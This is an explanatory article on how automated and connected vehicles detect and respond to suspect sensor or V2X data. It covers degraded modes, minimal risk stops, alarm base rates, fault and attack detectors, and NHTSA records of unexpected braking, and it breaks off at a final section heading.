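# How automated vehicles react when they suspect their sensor data is wrong: degraded driving, safe stops and passenger comfort

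## The data an automated vehicle relies on and its possible responses to bad data

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, so it needs constantly updated data about where the lanes run, what else is moving and what colour the traffic light shows. Some of this data comes from on-board sensors, which include cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and positioning equipment. A connected vehicle also uses received data, which other vehicles and roadside equipment send by radio in an exchange called V2X (vehicle-to-everything). Either kind of data can be wrong, for example because dirt covers a lens, a component breaks or somebody tampers with a message. Data that differs from what the vehicle's software expects is called an anomaly, and the software usually has to choose a reaction before anyone knows the cause.

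A car is travelling at 90 km/h when a radio message reports a stationary obstacle 150 m ahead, but the car's own sensors show an empty road. The obstacle may be real but hidden by a lorry or a bend, it may be in plain view but missed by the sensors, or the report may be false. The car will cover the 150 m in six seconds, and no single reaction suits all three cases. Braking hard for a false report jolts the passengers and may cause the driver behind to run into the car, while driving on could mean hitting a real obstacle at full speed.

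### What on-board sensors and received data contribute

*Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the strengths and limits of each instrument. Cameras capture colour and texture, so a car needs them to recognise traffic lights, but they work less well in poor light, in bad weather and at long distances. Lidar gives precise three-dimensional shape. Radar measures distance and uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure speed. It keeps working in fog, rain and snow. Satellite positioning can be accurate to centimetres with correction signals, though tunnels and tall buildings block or distort it. Because their weaknesses differ, one instrument can often serve as a check on another, but other vehicles, buildings and roadside structures limit the view of all of them.

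Received data can tell a car about things its own sensors cannot detect, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van or braking several cars ahead. However, the car then depends on the radio link and on the sender's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list late messages, lost messages and misaligned positions among the practical problems. A car at 25 m/s moves 2.5 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. If a sender misjudges its own heading by one degree, an object 100 m from the sender appears about 1.7 m to the side of its true position. That is about half the width of a lane, enough to make a vehicle parked on the shoulder appear to be in traffic.

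Four types of message matter for what follows. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, specifies the formats.

**Vehicle status (CAM, Cooperative Awareness Message).** A vehicle uses this message to report its position and motion at a given time, along with its size and type. Under ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026), a vehicle sends between one and ten of these messages a second, depending on how its movement changes and how busy the radio channel is. For example, it sends a new one when it has moved more than 4 m since the last. A car at 25 m/s covers 4 m in 0.16 seconds, so on a quiet channel it would send about six a second. A receiver soon has a short record of the sender's movement and can check whether each new position follows plausibly from the one before.

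In a **Collective Perception Message (CPM)**, the sender shares the vehicles, pedestrians, animals and other objects that its radar, lidar or cameras have detected. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) also has the sender describe its own sensing equipment and lets it attach a confidence level to each classification. The data can come from roadside cameras as well as from cars.

A **hazard warning (DENM, Decentralized Environmental Notification Message)** is triggered by an event such as a road hazard or an abnormal traffic condition. It gives the event's type and position, and ETSI provides for its distribution to every equipped station in a chosen geographical area. The original sender can later update or cancel the warning, and a different station can issue a negation, which announces that the event is over. The report in the example is a DENM. ETSI describes an application that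 shows a relevant warning to the driver, who then acts on it, but in a car without a driver, software has to judge how to respond.

**Traffic-light timing (SPaT, Signal Phase and Timing).** Roadside equipment broadcasts the current state of the traffic lights and a map message describing the lanes. *SECREDAS* (Van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues, 2023) reports a field trial that used all four types of data at an intersection in Helmond, the Netherlands.

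The four differ in how easily a receiving car can check them. The car's radar may already be tracking the vehicle that a status message describes, and its camera can check a SPaT message against the traffic light once the light is in view. A hazard warning is most useful when it describes a place the car cannot yet observe, but the car then has the least to check it against.

### Why a valid signature does not make a message true

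European V2X messages carry digital signatures. A trusted authority issues each vehicle a certificate and a pair of keys. The vehicle signs every message with its private key, which it stores in a tamper-resistant chip. Receivers verify the signature with the public key in the certificate. ETSI's certificates also state what the holder may send, so an ordinary car cannot pose as a vehicle with a special role. If the signature is valid, the receiver knows that a certified station sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. Vehicles change their certificates often to protect privacy, so the certificate identifies the sender only by an authorised pseudonym.

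A valid signature does not show that the data in a message is correct. As van der Ploeg and colleagues explain, the communication unit signs whatever values the rest of the vehicle supplies. If a positioning receiver is faulty, or an intruder has altered data inside the vehicle, the unit puts a valid signature on a false position. The signature ties the message to a certificate, so the system's operators can exclude the sender afterwards, but that is too late to help a car with six seconds to decide.

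So the receiver has to judge the content separately. One kind of check looks for contradictions within the messages. In the Helmond trial, software raised an alarm when the broadcast timing gave green to conflicting directions at once. Another kind compares messages with on-board sensors and flags a "ghost" when a message places a vehicle where those sensors detect none. This second check depends on what the sensors can see. An empty stretch of road in full view is evidence against the message, but the sensors cannot confirm or rule out a vehicle hidden behind a lorry. If the car treated both cases as evidence against the message, it would reject the warnings about hidden vehicles that received data is meant to provide.

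### Faults, attacks and rare real events

An anomaly can come from a fault, an attack or a rare real event. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the point at which a component or system stops behaving as intended. For example, a loose connector is a fault, and it causes a failure when it cuts off the camera image. In an attack, somebody deliberately causes the false data. In a rare real event, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, the data is correct but the situation is unusual.

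Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential sources of sensor data anomalies for autonomous vehicles*, divide the causes more finely, into four:

- a fault elsewhere in the vehicle, which a healthy sensor correctly registers
- surroundings that a working sensor cannot cope with, such as extreme weather
- a cyber-attack
- a fault or design weakness in the sensor itself

They describe diagnosis as finding a function f that maps a symptom aᵢ to its source sⱼ. This is difficult because one symptom can have several sources, so the data alone is often not enough to identify the right one. For example, a sudden jump in a car's reported position could come from satellite signals reflecting off tall buildings, a failing receiver or tampering.

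The right reaction to suspect data depends on the cause. A sensor fault may last until somebody repairs it, so it makes little sense to drive on for an hour hoping it will go away, whereas fog clears on its own. An attacker can choose the moment and may also falsify several sources so that they agree, which weakens the usual remedy of checking a second source. Unusual data can also be a correct warning of a rare event, such as a mattress on the road, so it is dangerous for software to discard everything unusual as an error. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which the software reports an anomaly although the data is sound.

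### Operating limits, drivers and the minimal risk condition

Designers build each automated driving system to operate under stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). These conditions can cover geography, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features. A shuttle's domain might be one district, in daylight, without snow. If the designer also makes a working radio link or an accurate position a condition, losing that data can take the vehicle out of its domain.

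How a vehicle can respond to bad data depends on whether a person is ready to drive. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, separates driver support features, such as highway or parking assistance, from automated driving systems because a human must supervise the former continuously. Automated systems are usually graded from Level 3 to Level 5. At Level 3 a person must take over when prompted, while Level 4 and 5 systems have to manage without one. Even a Level 3 vehicle needs a way to stop by itself, because the person may not respond. Under EU rules for fully automated vehicles, a vehicle with both a manual and an automated mode may switch between them only at a standstill, so a person cannot take over while it is moving. A remote operator may request that the vehicle begin a stop but may not drive it.

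When an automated vehicle cannot safely continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). The Commission defines the MRC as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which is a weaker requirement than the word "minimal" suggests. The first version of *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a definition from the British standards body BSI, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later, BSI changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk.

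"Minimal risk condition" can also refer to two different outcomes, and the difference matters a good deal when data is bad. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the *attainable* condition, which the vehicle can reach given all its faults, from the *expected* condition, which it ought to reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring defects in the driving system itself. For example, a car that loses its side-facing cameras next to a wide, empty shoulder may only be able to stop in its lane, although anybody watching would expect it to pull over.

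The vocabulary is also changing. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They use the term "mitigated risk condition". A draft amendment from May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to that condition. The older terms remain in EU law and in most research.

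### The possible responses, from mildest to most severe

The mildest response is to discard the suspect data and drive on at the same speed. This works where other sources cover the same stretch of road or the problem is brief. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on automated valet parking, allows a car to continue its trip at once if a brief positioning error made it falsely appear to have left its permitted area.

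The next possible response is to slow down. The car treats the report as possibly true and brakes gently, which gains time and shortens the distance it would need to stop. This response is called a cautious state when it is a temporary mode that lasts until the car's own sensors confirm or refute the hazard.

A degraded mode lasts longer, and the vehicle continues to drive itself with fewer functions, a lower speed or wider margins. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) gives a practical way to define each mode, in which engineers list the subsystems that must be free of faults and the conditions and functions that the mode allows. A car that has lost its radio link might then be fit to drive on a clear road at 60 km/h but not through a blind junction.

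Stopping in a chosen place is a more severe response. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft UN guidance in which the vehicle comes to a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples of stopping places are the lane itself, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot. Driving further to find a good place means relying for longer on data the vehicle has reason to doubt.

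The last resort is to brake immediately to a stop in the lane. This relies least on the sensors but requires the most from drivers behind. The international standard for these manoeuvres, outlined in iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1* (2024), covers stops in the lane and on the shoulder, but not the detection methods that trigger them. It therefore does not specify how strong the evidence of a problem must be before the software ends the journey.

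### Distances and times

Whether a response is still open to the car depends on some simple mechanics. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

stopping distance = v²/2a + v × t

where v is its speed, a its deceleration and t the reaction time before the brakes act. At 25 m/s, with firm braking of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, that comes to 62.5 m plus 12.5 m, or 75 m. Speed enters the braking term as a square, so a car at half the speed needs a quarter of the braking distance.

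Turned round, the same relation gives the required deceleration, the constant braking that would stop the car just before an object at distance d:

required deceleration = v²/2d

For the reported obstacle at 150 m this is 2.1 m/s², if the brakes act immediately.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the stationary obstacle, it is 150 m divided by 25 m/s, or 6 seconds. For crossing traffic, the Commission uses a variant that divides the car's distance from the other road user's line of travel by the car's own speed. Both calculations assume constant speeds, so TTC measures urgency and does not forecast a crash.

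Post-encroachment time is the observed interval between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other arriving there. If a cyclist clears a crossing point and a car reaches it 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Researchers use it to count near misses.

In the example, the formulas quantify the downside of waiting for better evidence. The table assumes the car holds 25 m/s while it waits and then brakes without further delay.

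| Time spent waiting | Distance left | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 150 m | 6 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 2 s | 100 m | 4 s | 3.1 m/s² |
| 3 s | 75 m | 3 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 4 s | 50 m | 2 s | 6.3 m/s² |
| 5 s | 25 m | 1 s | 12.5 m/s² |

Waiting up to two seconds before braking makes little difference to how hard the car must brake. By the fourth second it needs something close to an emergency stop, and by the fifth it needs more grip than ordinary tyres have on a dry road.

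## Deciding whether to react to an alarm

### What a detector passes on

A detector is software that compares incoming data with predicted values. The difference between a predicted value and the reported one is called the residual. If the car ahead was 100 m away a tenth of a second ago and the distance was closing at 10 m/s, the next reading should be about 99 m, so a reading of 90 m leaves a residual of 9 m. Small residuals occur all the time because sensors are noisy and drivers change speed, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold.

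Ghosh and Roy (2025), in *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO*, simulated a platoon, a string of cars that coordinate their speed by radio. Each car's detector predicted the gap to the car in front. The residual was the squared error of that prediction minus the squared error for the car ahead, so a disturbance from further up the string did not automatically raise the residual of every car behind it. The alarm threshold was 4 in highway driving and 1 in urban driving, which correspond to errors of 2 m and 1 m if the car ahead has none. Ghosh and Roy chose these values after looking at the residuals that occur without an attack. A lower threshold catches smaller falsifications but raises more false alarms.

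An alarm comes with a delay because a residual may need time to grow past the threshold. Some detectors also identify the faulty source. In the platoon study, a second stage does this only after the first alarm. It predicts the gap again using the messages that the car actually received from the vehicle in front. If a large error remains, those messages cannot explain the car's behaviour, and the fault lies in the instructions from the roadside. Once the source is known, the vehicle can ignore it and keep using the rest of its data.

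### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. In an example with invented figures, some of a car's data is corrupted on 1 in 10,000 approaches to a junction. The detector catches 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the approaches where the data is sound.

In a million approaches, 100 involve corrupted data, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 produce about 1,000 false alarms. So of roughly 1,095 alarms only 95 are real, which gives

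p = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%

where p is the chance that a given alarm is true.

Even if the detector caught every corrupted case, p would rise only to about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 49%. The frequency of bad data matters just as much. If data were corrupted on 1 approach in 1,000, about half of the original detector's alarms would be correct, compared with about 1% at 1 in 100,000. A manufacturer can estimate the frequency of component faults from repair records, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because an attacker chooses when and where to act.

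### When a reaction pays

An 8.7% chance can still justify a reaction. Let B be the benefit of reacting when the alarm is true and C the cost of reacting when it is false, both measured in the same unit of harm. On average the reaction pays if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or B/C > (1 − p)/p

For the invented detector, the right-hand side is about 10.5, so a reaction is worthwhile only if its benefit on a true alarm is at least 10.5 times its harm on a false one.

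Gentle slowing can meet that condition more easily than emergency braking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that gentle slowing has a benefit of 20 on a true alarm and a harm of 1 on a false one, while emergency braking has a benefit of 100 and a harm of 30. The ratios of benefit to harm are 20 and about 3.3, so only gentle slowing meets the condition. The table shows the average net benefit per alarm as the evidence gets stronger.

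| Chance that the alarm is true | Gentle slowing | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.6 | −27.4 |
| 8.7% | +0.8 | −18.7 |
| 30% | +5.3 | +9.0 |
| 90% | +17.9 | +87.0 |

Gentle slowing is better than not reacting once the alarm has about a 5% chance of being true. Emergency braking is better than not reacting from about 23%, and better than gentle slowing from about 27%. Assigning different harms to the outcomes would change these thresholds, but their order stays the same as long as emergency braking does more good than gentle slowing when the alarm is true and has a lower ratio of benefit to harm.

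The rule needs a realistic value of p. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that attach calibrated uncertainty to what they detect, so that later software can set its intervention thresholds accordingly. "Calibrated" means that among alarms with a stated probability of 30%, about 30% turn out to be true. With a plain yes-or-no alarm, the software has to assume the same average probability whether the residual barely passed the alarm threshold or exceeded it tenfold.

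Discarding data is also a reaction, and if the alarm is false, the vehicle loses a correct warning. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020) argue in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* that this can be as dangerous as missing a fault, for instance when a detector mistakes sudden braking ahead for bad data. Their detector reduces this risk by including the leading vehicle's movement in its prediction, so a change caused by real traffic produces a smaller residual.

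### What unneeded braking has cost

The harm from a false alarm is hard to estimate in advance, but US records of cars that braked for no visible reason give some idea of it. These cars had treated a non-existent obstacle as real or slowed for some other mistaken reason, rather than because they suspected a data fault, but the braking affects passengers and the drivers behind in the same way.

The largest record of unexpected braking covers the 2021–2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, about 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, or roughly one for every 27 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10–20 mph (16–32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s². The braking came from cruise control and the more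 advanced driver-assistance modes, and NHTSA treats it as separate from automatic emergency braking.

NHTSA identified no crashes. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. A driverless car would have no driver to override the braking, so the absence of crashes does not directly apply to driverless cars.

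Emergency braking has a worse record. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the 2017–2022 Honda CR-V and 2018–2022 Accord to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA had received 1,294 consumer complaints of unneeded emergency braking in these cars. Across all its sources, it listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the problem. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. However, Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin to dealers dated 24 July, attributes possible "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to software programming issues and provides an update for the 2018–20 Accord and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its analysis.

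A second engineering analysis covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries as of when the analysis began.

The Tesla and Honda records fit the decision rule, since crashes appear only in the record for Honda's system, which can brake harder. This is weak evidence, though, because complaints are voluntary, the Tesla complaints rose around news coverage, and NHTSA had not established that braking caused the Honda crashes. The records also do not show how often these systems braked correctly, so they cannot be used to calculate the ratio of benefit to harm.

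Driving software can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software. The software allegedly failed to detect its own degraded state in poor visibility and to warn the driver properly. NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, a step that can either end an inquiry or lead to an engineering analysis.

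### Detection delay as distance

At 25 m/s, a vehicle travels 2.5 m for every tenth of a second its detector takes to identify a problem. Detection times in two simulation studies differ by a factor of 45.

| Case | Time to detect | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| CyFence, severe tampering | 0.176 s | 4.4 m |
| CyFence, mild tampering | 0.88 s | 22 m |
| Platoon, roadside link jammed | within 5 s | up to 125 m |
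| Platoon, false roadside instruction | within 6 s | up to 150 m |
| Platoon, false data from another car | within 8 s | up to 200 m |

The distances come from applying one speed to all the results, not from the simulations. The 8-second case, for instance, used an urban driving pattern.

CyFence is fast because it checks one component whose correct behaviour engineers can calculate in advance. In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) applied it to the controller of an anti-lock braking system, which keeps wheel slip close to the level that gives the best grip. CyFence calculates upper and lower bounds for the slip, which both move closer to that level as braking continues. If the slip crosses either bound, CyFence switches to a backup controller. The check runs in a protected part of the processor, and the controller repeats its calculation every five milliseconds.

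In the simulation, a car with an intact controller took 62.87 m to brake from 35 m/s to 5 m/s. Severe tampering added 27.81 m, which CyFence cut to 0.99 m. Mild tampering took five times as long to detect but added only 0.76 m even without CyFence. With CyFence, medium tampering added the most distance, 1.32 m, because it was harmful enough to matter and took longer than severe tampering to cross a bound and be detected.

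False data is harder to detect in a platoon, where the detector monitors the gap between two moving cars. A false acceleration value first changes the car's speed, which then changes the gap. If the value makes a car accelerate by an extra 0.1 m/s² and nothing corrects it, the gap error after t seconds is ½ × 0.1 × t² metres, so it reaches 1 m after about 4.5 seconds. Real traffic also varies more than the slip of a braked wheel, so the detector needs a higher alarm threshold.

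The platoon's second stage, which identifies the source, took even longer. It needed up to 14 seconds after the first alarm with the false roadside instruction and up to 8 seconds with the jammed link. A car six seconds from a reported obstacle cannot wait for either stage, so its immediate reaction must be based on a faster check. Detection this slow can still protect the rest of the journey.

CyFence does not check whether a hazard warning is true, because Longari and colleagues assume that data from external sensors is correct and look for tampering inside the controller. The 0.176 seconds they report shows how quickly software can act when it has firm limits to compare against, but a warning about a hidden stretch of road comes with no such limits.

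### Waiting for repeated alarms

A vehicle can reduce false alarms by reacting only when an alarm repeats. If the invented detector had to raise two independent alarms, the false-alarm rate would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. The chance that an alarm is true would rise from 8.7% for a single alarm to almost 99% for a double one. The detector would also miss more corrupted cases, because it would raise both alarms in only about 90% of them.

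Successive readings from one sensor are rarely independent. A radar reflection from a bridge can last a second, and at ten readings a second it could cause ten false alarms in a row. Those ten alarms would carry little more information than one. An alarm from a different kind of sensor is stronger evidence, unless the same fog or attacker has affected both sensors.

Waiting for repeated alarms also means the vehicle travels farther before it reacts. At ten readings a second, a rule that requires three alarms in a row adds at least 0.2 seconds after the first, or 5 m at 25 m/s. A rule that requires ten adds at least 0.9 seconds, or 22.5 m. Designers can limit the delay by requiring, say, three alarms in the last five readings, so that one normal reading does not restart the count.

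How well a repeated-alarm rule works depends on the kind of anomaly. Wang and colleagues distinguish a single sharp jump from increased noise, a constant offset and a gradual drift. The rule ignores a single jump, during which the vehicle can often rely on its own prediction, and responds to an offset that lasts. A gradual drift is harder to handle because each reading differs little from the one before. The first alarm may therefore come late, and waiting for more alarms delays the reaction further.

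The decision rule can avoid part of this problem by requiring less repetition for milder reactions. A vehicle could ease off the accelerator at the first alarm and brake firmly only when a second source confirms it.

If a vehicle reacts whenever the residual is above 4, a residual that moves between 3.9 and 4.1 would make it repeatedly slow down and speed up. Separate thresholds for starting and ending the reaction prevent this. For example, the vehicle might start reacting when the residual rises above 4 and end its reaction only when the residual falls below 2. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a heating thermostat uses it to avoid switching the boiler on and off every few seconds.

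### Choosing between conflicting commands

Sometimes several faults could explain a contradiction in the data, and the driver and the automated system issue different commands. *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) presents software for this situation, called CADCA (Context-Aware Detection and resolution of Control Anomalies). Many cars use a fixed order of priority, in which, for example, automatic emergency braking overrides the driver. Chen and Shin warn against fixed priorities, citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic system with priority over the pilots acted on data from a faulty sensor and the pilots could not disable it in time.

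CADCA first checks the data in small groups. One group contains a vehicle's speed, acceleration and successive positions, which must be consistent with the laws of motion. Another contains the positions of two cars and the measured distance between them. If a group fails the check, at least one value in it must be wrong. Most values belong to several groups, so the pattern of failures narrows down which values are wrong.

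Usually more than one explanation remains, so CADCA builds several "local views", each a possible version of the traffic around the car. One view assumes the fewest wrong values, another the fewest faulty vehicles, and a third that the car's own data is correct. Others assume that the car itself is faulty, either alone or along with other vehicles. In each view, CADCA replaces the values assumed to be wrong with estimates from the remaining data or, if it can't estimate them, with the last values it found correct.

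It then tests both commands in every view. A command counts as unsafe if the time to collision is at or below a limit, which is at least 4.5 seconds and rises when the car needs longer to avoid the crash. Three rules settle the choice:

- If neither command is unsafe in any view, CADCA executes the driver's.
- If only one is unsafe in any view, CADCA executes the other.
- If both are unsafe, CADCA executes the one with the longer time to collision in the most likely view.

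The second rule does not use probabilities, so a single view that predicts a collision is enough to block a command. That is reasonable when the alternative has only minor drawbacks. It would be less reasonable if the alternative were hard braking in front of close traffic. The collision test would detect that danger only if it included the vehicles behind.

For the third rule, CADCA keeps a history of anomalies for each vehicle and updates it ten times a second. A vehicle's score is the share of its records that show an anomaly, plus an extra weight for recent anomalies, capped at 1. The extra weight rises with each new anomaly and falls gradually with normal records. A new vehicle starts with a bad score because CADCA counts missing records as anomalies. If the designer required 20 records, a vehicle with five normal ones would score 0.75. CADCA treats the view that best matches these scores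 as the most likely.

Chen and Shin tested CADCA in more than 15,700 simulated cases, each with at least one command that would have led to a collision. The success rate is the share of cases in which CADCA prevented the collision by blocking a dangerous command. It varied with the situation and with how much of one vehicle's data was false. The headline figure of 98% applies to rear-end situations, in which the vehicle in front brakes suddenly.

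| Situation | One false speed value | Whole report false |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | over 98% | over 92% |
| Unsafe lane change | about 93% or more | 42–64% |
| Possible side collision | over 98% | over 92% |
| Intersection | over 98% | 42–64% |

The low figures occur when the other vehicle is manoeuvring, because a wholly false report contains no information about that vehicle's real movements. CADCA may detect nothing if someone falsifies data from several vehicles so that it all agrees, and Chen and Shin place that case outside its scope.

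In tests with one false speed value, CADCA never blocked a command it should have allowed. When the car's own sensors were also degraded, the rate of wrongly blocked commands stayed below 3% in most situations, but it reached 10.5% in the side-collision cases in which the sensors detected objects only a tenth of the time.

None of these rates can be used directly in a base-rate calculation for ordinary driving, because every test case contained a dangerous command. On a normal journey almost every command is safe, so even a small rate of wrong blocking could produce more unneeded interventions than useful ones. The simulation also limited braking and acceleration to 2 m/s², so it does not show how CADCA would choose when one of the commands is an emergency stop. CADCA is fast enough, taking 33.3 milliseconds with 50 vehicles on a 2016 laptop, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 0.8 m.

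### When normal driving can resume

An alarm can stop while the data is still wrong. A vehicle that has stopped using a source may also have stopped checking it, which leaves no residual to raise an alarm. Many detectors also correct their predictions with each new reading, so if a false offset persists, the prediction can move towards the false value until the residual shrinks.

The vehicle therefore needs to keep checking a source it has stopped relying on, and the residual should stay below the exit threshold for a set time before the vehicle uses the source again. That time can depend on the cause. The EU's valet-parking rules let a car continue at once after a brief positioning error, but a sensor that has failed three times in ten minutes is probably still faulty. A sensible design would lengthen the wait after each repeat failure and, after several, stop using the source for the rest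 of the journey.

The car should also have evidence from a different source before it returns to normal driving. For the obstacle reported 150 m ahead, the car's own sensors would need a clear view of the whole reported position, including any part that a lorry had hidden. A cancellation message from the original sender is useful if the hazard has gone, but it does little to show whether the sender was reliable.

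If the source stays faulty, the vehicle can resume its normal speed only if the remaining sources provide all the data it needs to drive at that speed. At 25 m/s, with the braking and reaction time assumed earlier, it needs a reliable view of at least 75 m of road. The vehicle should then accelerate gradually, so that it does not have to brake sharply if another alarm follows soon after.

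## Driving on without the suspect data

When a vehicle drives on without a suspect source, its software marks the source as untrusted and leaves its readings out when combining the sensor data. This makes the combined estimate less certain, so the vehicle needs wider safety margins. How well this works depends on what the remaining sources cover. A car at a junction may have three sensors of its own to replace a roadside camera, but a car on a motorway may be following another so closely that the distance is safe only with a working radio link.

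### What exclusion does to the estimate

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sources into one estimate of where each object is. Suppose three sensors each locate a pedestrian with a typical error of 0.3 m. If their errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of 0.3/√3, or 0.17 m. With only two sensors, the error rises to 0.21 m, so losing one of several good sources reduces accuracy only slightly.

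A common tool for fusion is the Kalman filter, which repeats two steps many times a second. It predicts the pedestrian's next position from the last estimate, then corrects the prediction when a reading arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

The gain K determines how far the reading moves the estimate. It is high for an accurate sensor and low for a noisy one. The software excludes a sensor by setting its gain to zero.

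The filter also calculates its own uncertainty, P:

P after prediction = A × P × Aᵀ + Q

P after correction = (I − K × H) × P

A describes how present errors affect the next prediction (an error in speed soon becomes an error in position), and Q accounts for movement the model cannot predict. H relates the estimate to what the sensor measures, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. With K at zero, the correction leaves P unchanged, so the uncertainty keeps growing until a reading arrives from a trusted source.

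If no trusted source remains, the uncertainty in the filter's predictions grows quickly. Suppose the filter starts with typical errors of 0.1 m in a pedestrian's position, 0.3 m/s in speed and 0.5 m/s² in acceleration. A margin of twice the typical position error would start at 0.2 m and reach 0.8 m after one second, 2.3 m after two and 4.9 m after three. A car can leave an extra 0.8 m when it passes a pedestrian, but 4.9 m is more than the width of a lane. The car can therefore rely on prediction alone for a second or two before it has to slow down.

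### Roadside data at a junction

In *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021), Van der Ploeg, Smit and colleagues simulated a car that approaches a junction while tracking a pedestrian or cyclist. The car has radar, lidar and a camera, and receives positions from a roadside camera that an attacker has compromised. The car may stop unnecessarily, with traffic behind it, if the false data places a waiting pedestrian in the road, or may not brake at all if the data places a crossing pedestrian at the kerb.

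Their filter estimates the pedestrian's position, heading, speed, turning rate and acceleration. It assumes that acceleration and turning rate stay constant from one step to the next, which is reasonable for somebody on foot. For each measured quantity, the software averages the last 30 squared residuals and reports a fault when the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold for position is 0.18, so a constant residual has to exceed about 0.42 m to trigger it. A single wrong reading has to be off by about 2.3 m, because it is averaged with the other 29.

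The software then excludes only the affected quantity. If the roadside position is wrong but the speed passes the test, the filter keeps using the speed. This suits a misaligned camera but is riskier after an attack, since an intruder who can falsify one value can probably falsify the others. The software keeps checking the excluded quantity and readmits it as soon as the average falls back to the same threshold.

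The researchers ran 50 tests with three kinds of fault:

- ten single jumps of 0.1 to 10 m, each lasting 0.05 seconds
- 20 constant offsets of 0.1 to 3 m, lasting between 0.25 and 2.5 seconds
- 20 gradual drifts of 0.1 to 3 m/s, over the same durations

The software detected 72% of the faults. In 6% of the tests it also reported a fault in a healthy sensor. The detection rate depends heavily on the choice of tests, which included some faults too small to matter. For instance, a drift of 0.1 m/s for a quarter of a second shifts the pedestrian's measured position by 2.5 cm.

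A more serious weakness is that the software can mistake healthy sensors for faulty ones. It needs several readings to detect a fault, and until then the faulty data still feeds into the estimate. A large fault can pull the estimate so far from the truth that the healthy sensors appear to be wrong. When van der Ploeg and colleagues removed the radar and lidar, leaving one on-board camera and the roadside unit, detection fell only slightly, to 68%, but false alarms on healthy sensors rose to 22%. Since the same rule excludes any source that fails the test, the car could discard good data when it has few sources left.

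Van der Ploeg and colleagues accept that their method needs redundant sensors, and they suggest adding the pedestrian's predicted intentions to the model. Software could also store the last few seconds of readings and, after detecting a fault, recalculate the estimate without the faulty source to remove the error it had already introduced.

The simulation provides only limited evidence about driving on. The pedestrian was in view of every on-board sensor when each fault began, so the tests leave out hidden pedestrians, for whom roadside data is most useful. The study also measured fault detection but not the car's braking, although the researchers expect a better estimate to make the reaction safer and more comfortable.

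Software can reduce a suspect source's influence without excluding it entirely. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) give each vehicle or roadside unit a trust score between 0 and 1, and a source with a low score has less influence on the combined picture. Each reported object also has a trust score, and the software can flag or remove an object with a low one.

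MATE updates the scores by comparing what a source reported with what it should have been able to see. It traces the lidar beams to find which areas are hidden behind objects, so a car does not lose trust for missing a pedestrian behind a lorry. In simulated attacks, MATE removed 94% of the extra error that the attackers caused in the number and positions of objects. It identified compromised sources with nearly 90% accuracy. MATE runs on a central computer that must itself be trustworthy, so a car using the result still depends on one outside source.

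### Following another car without its radio data

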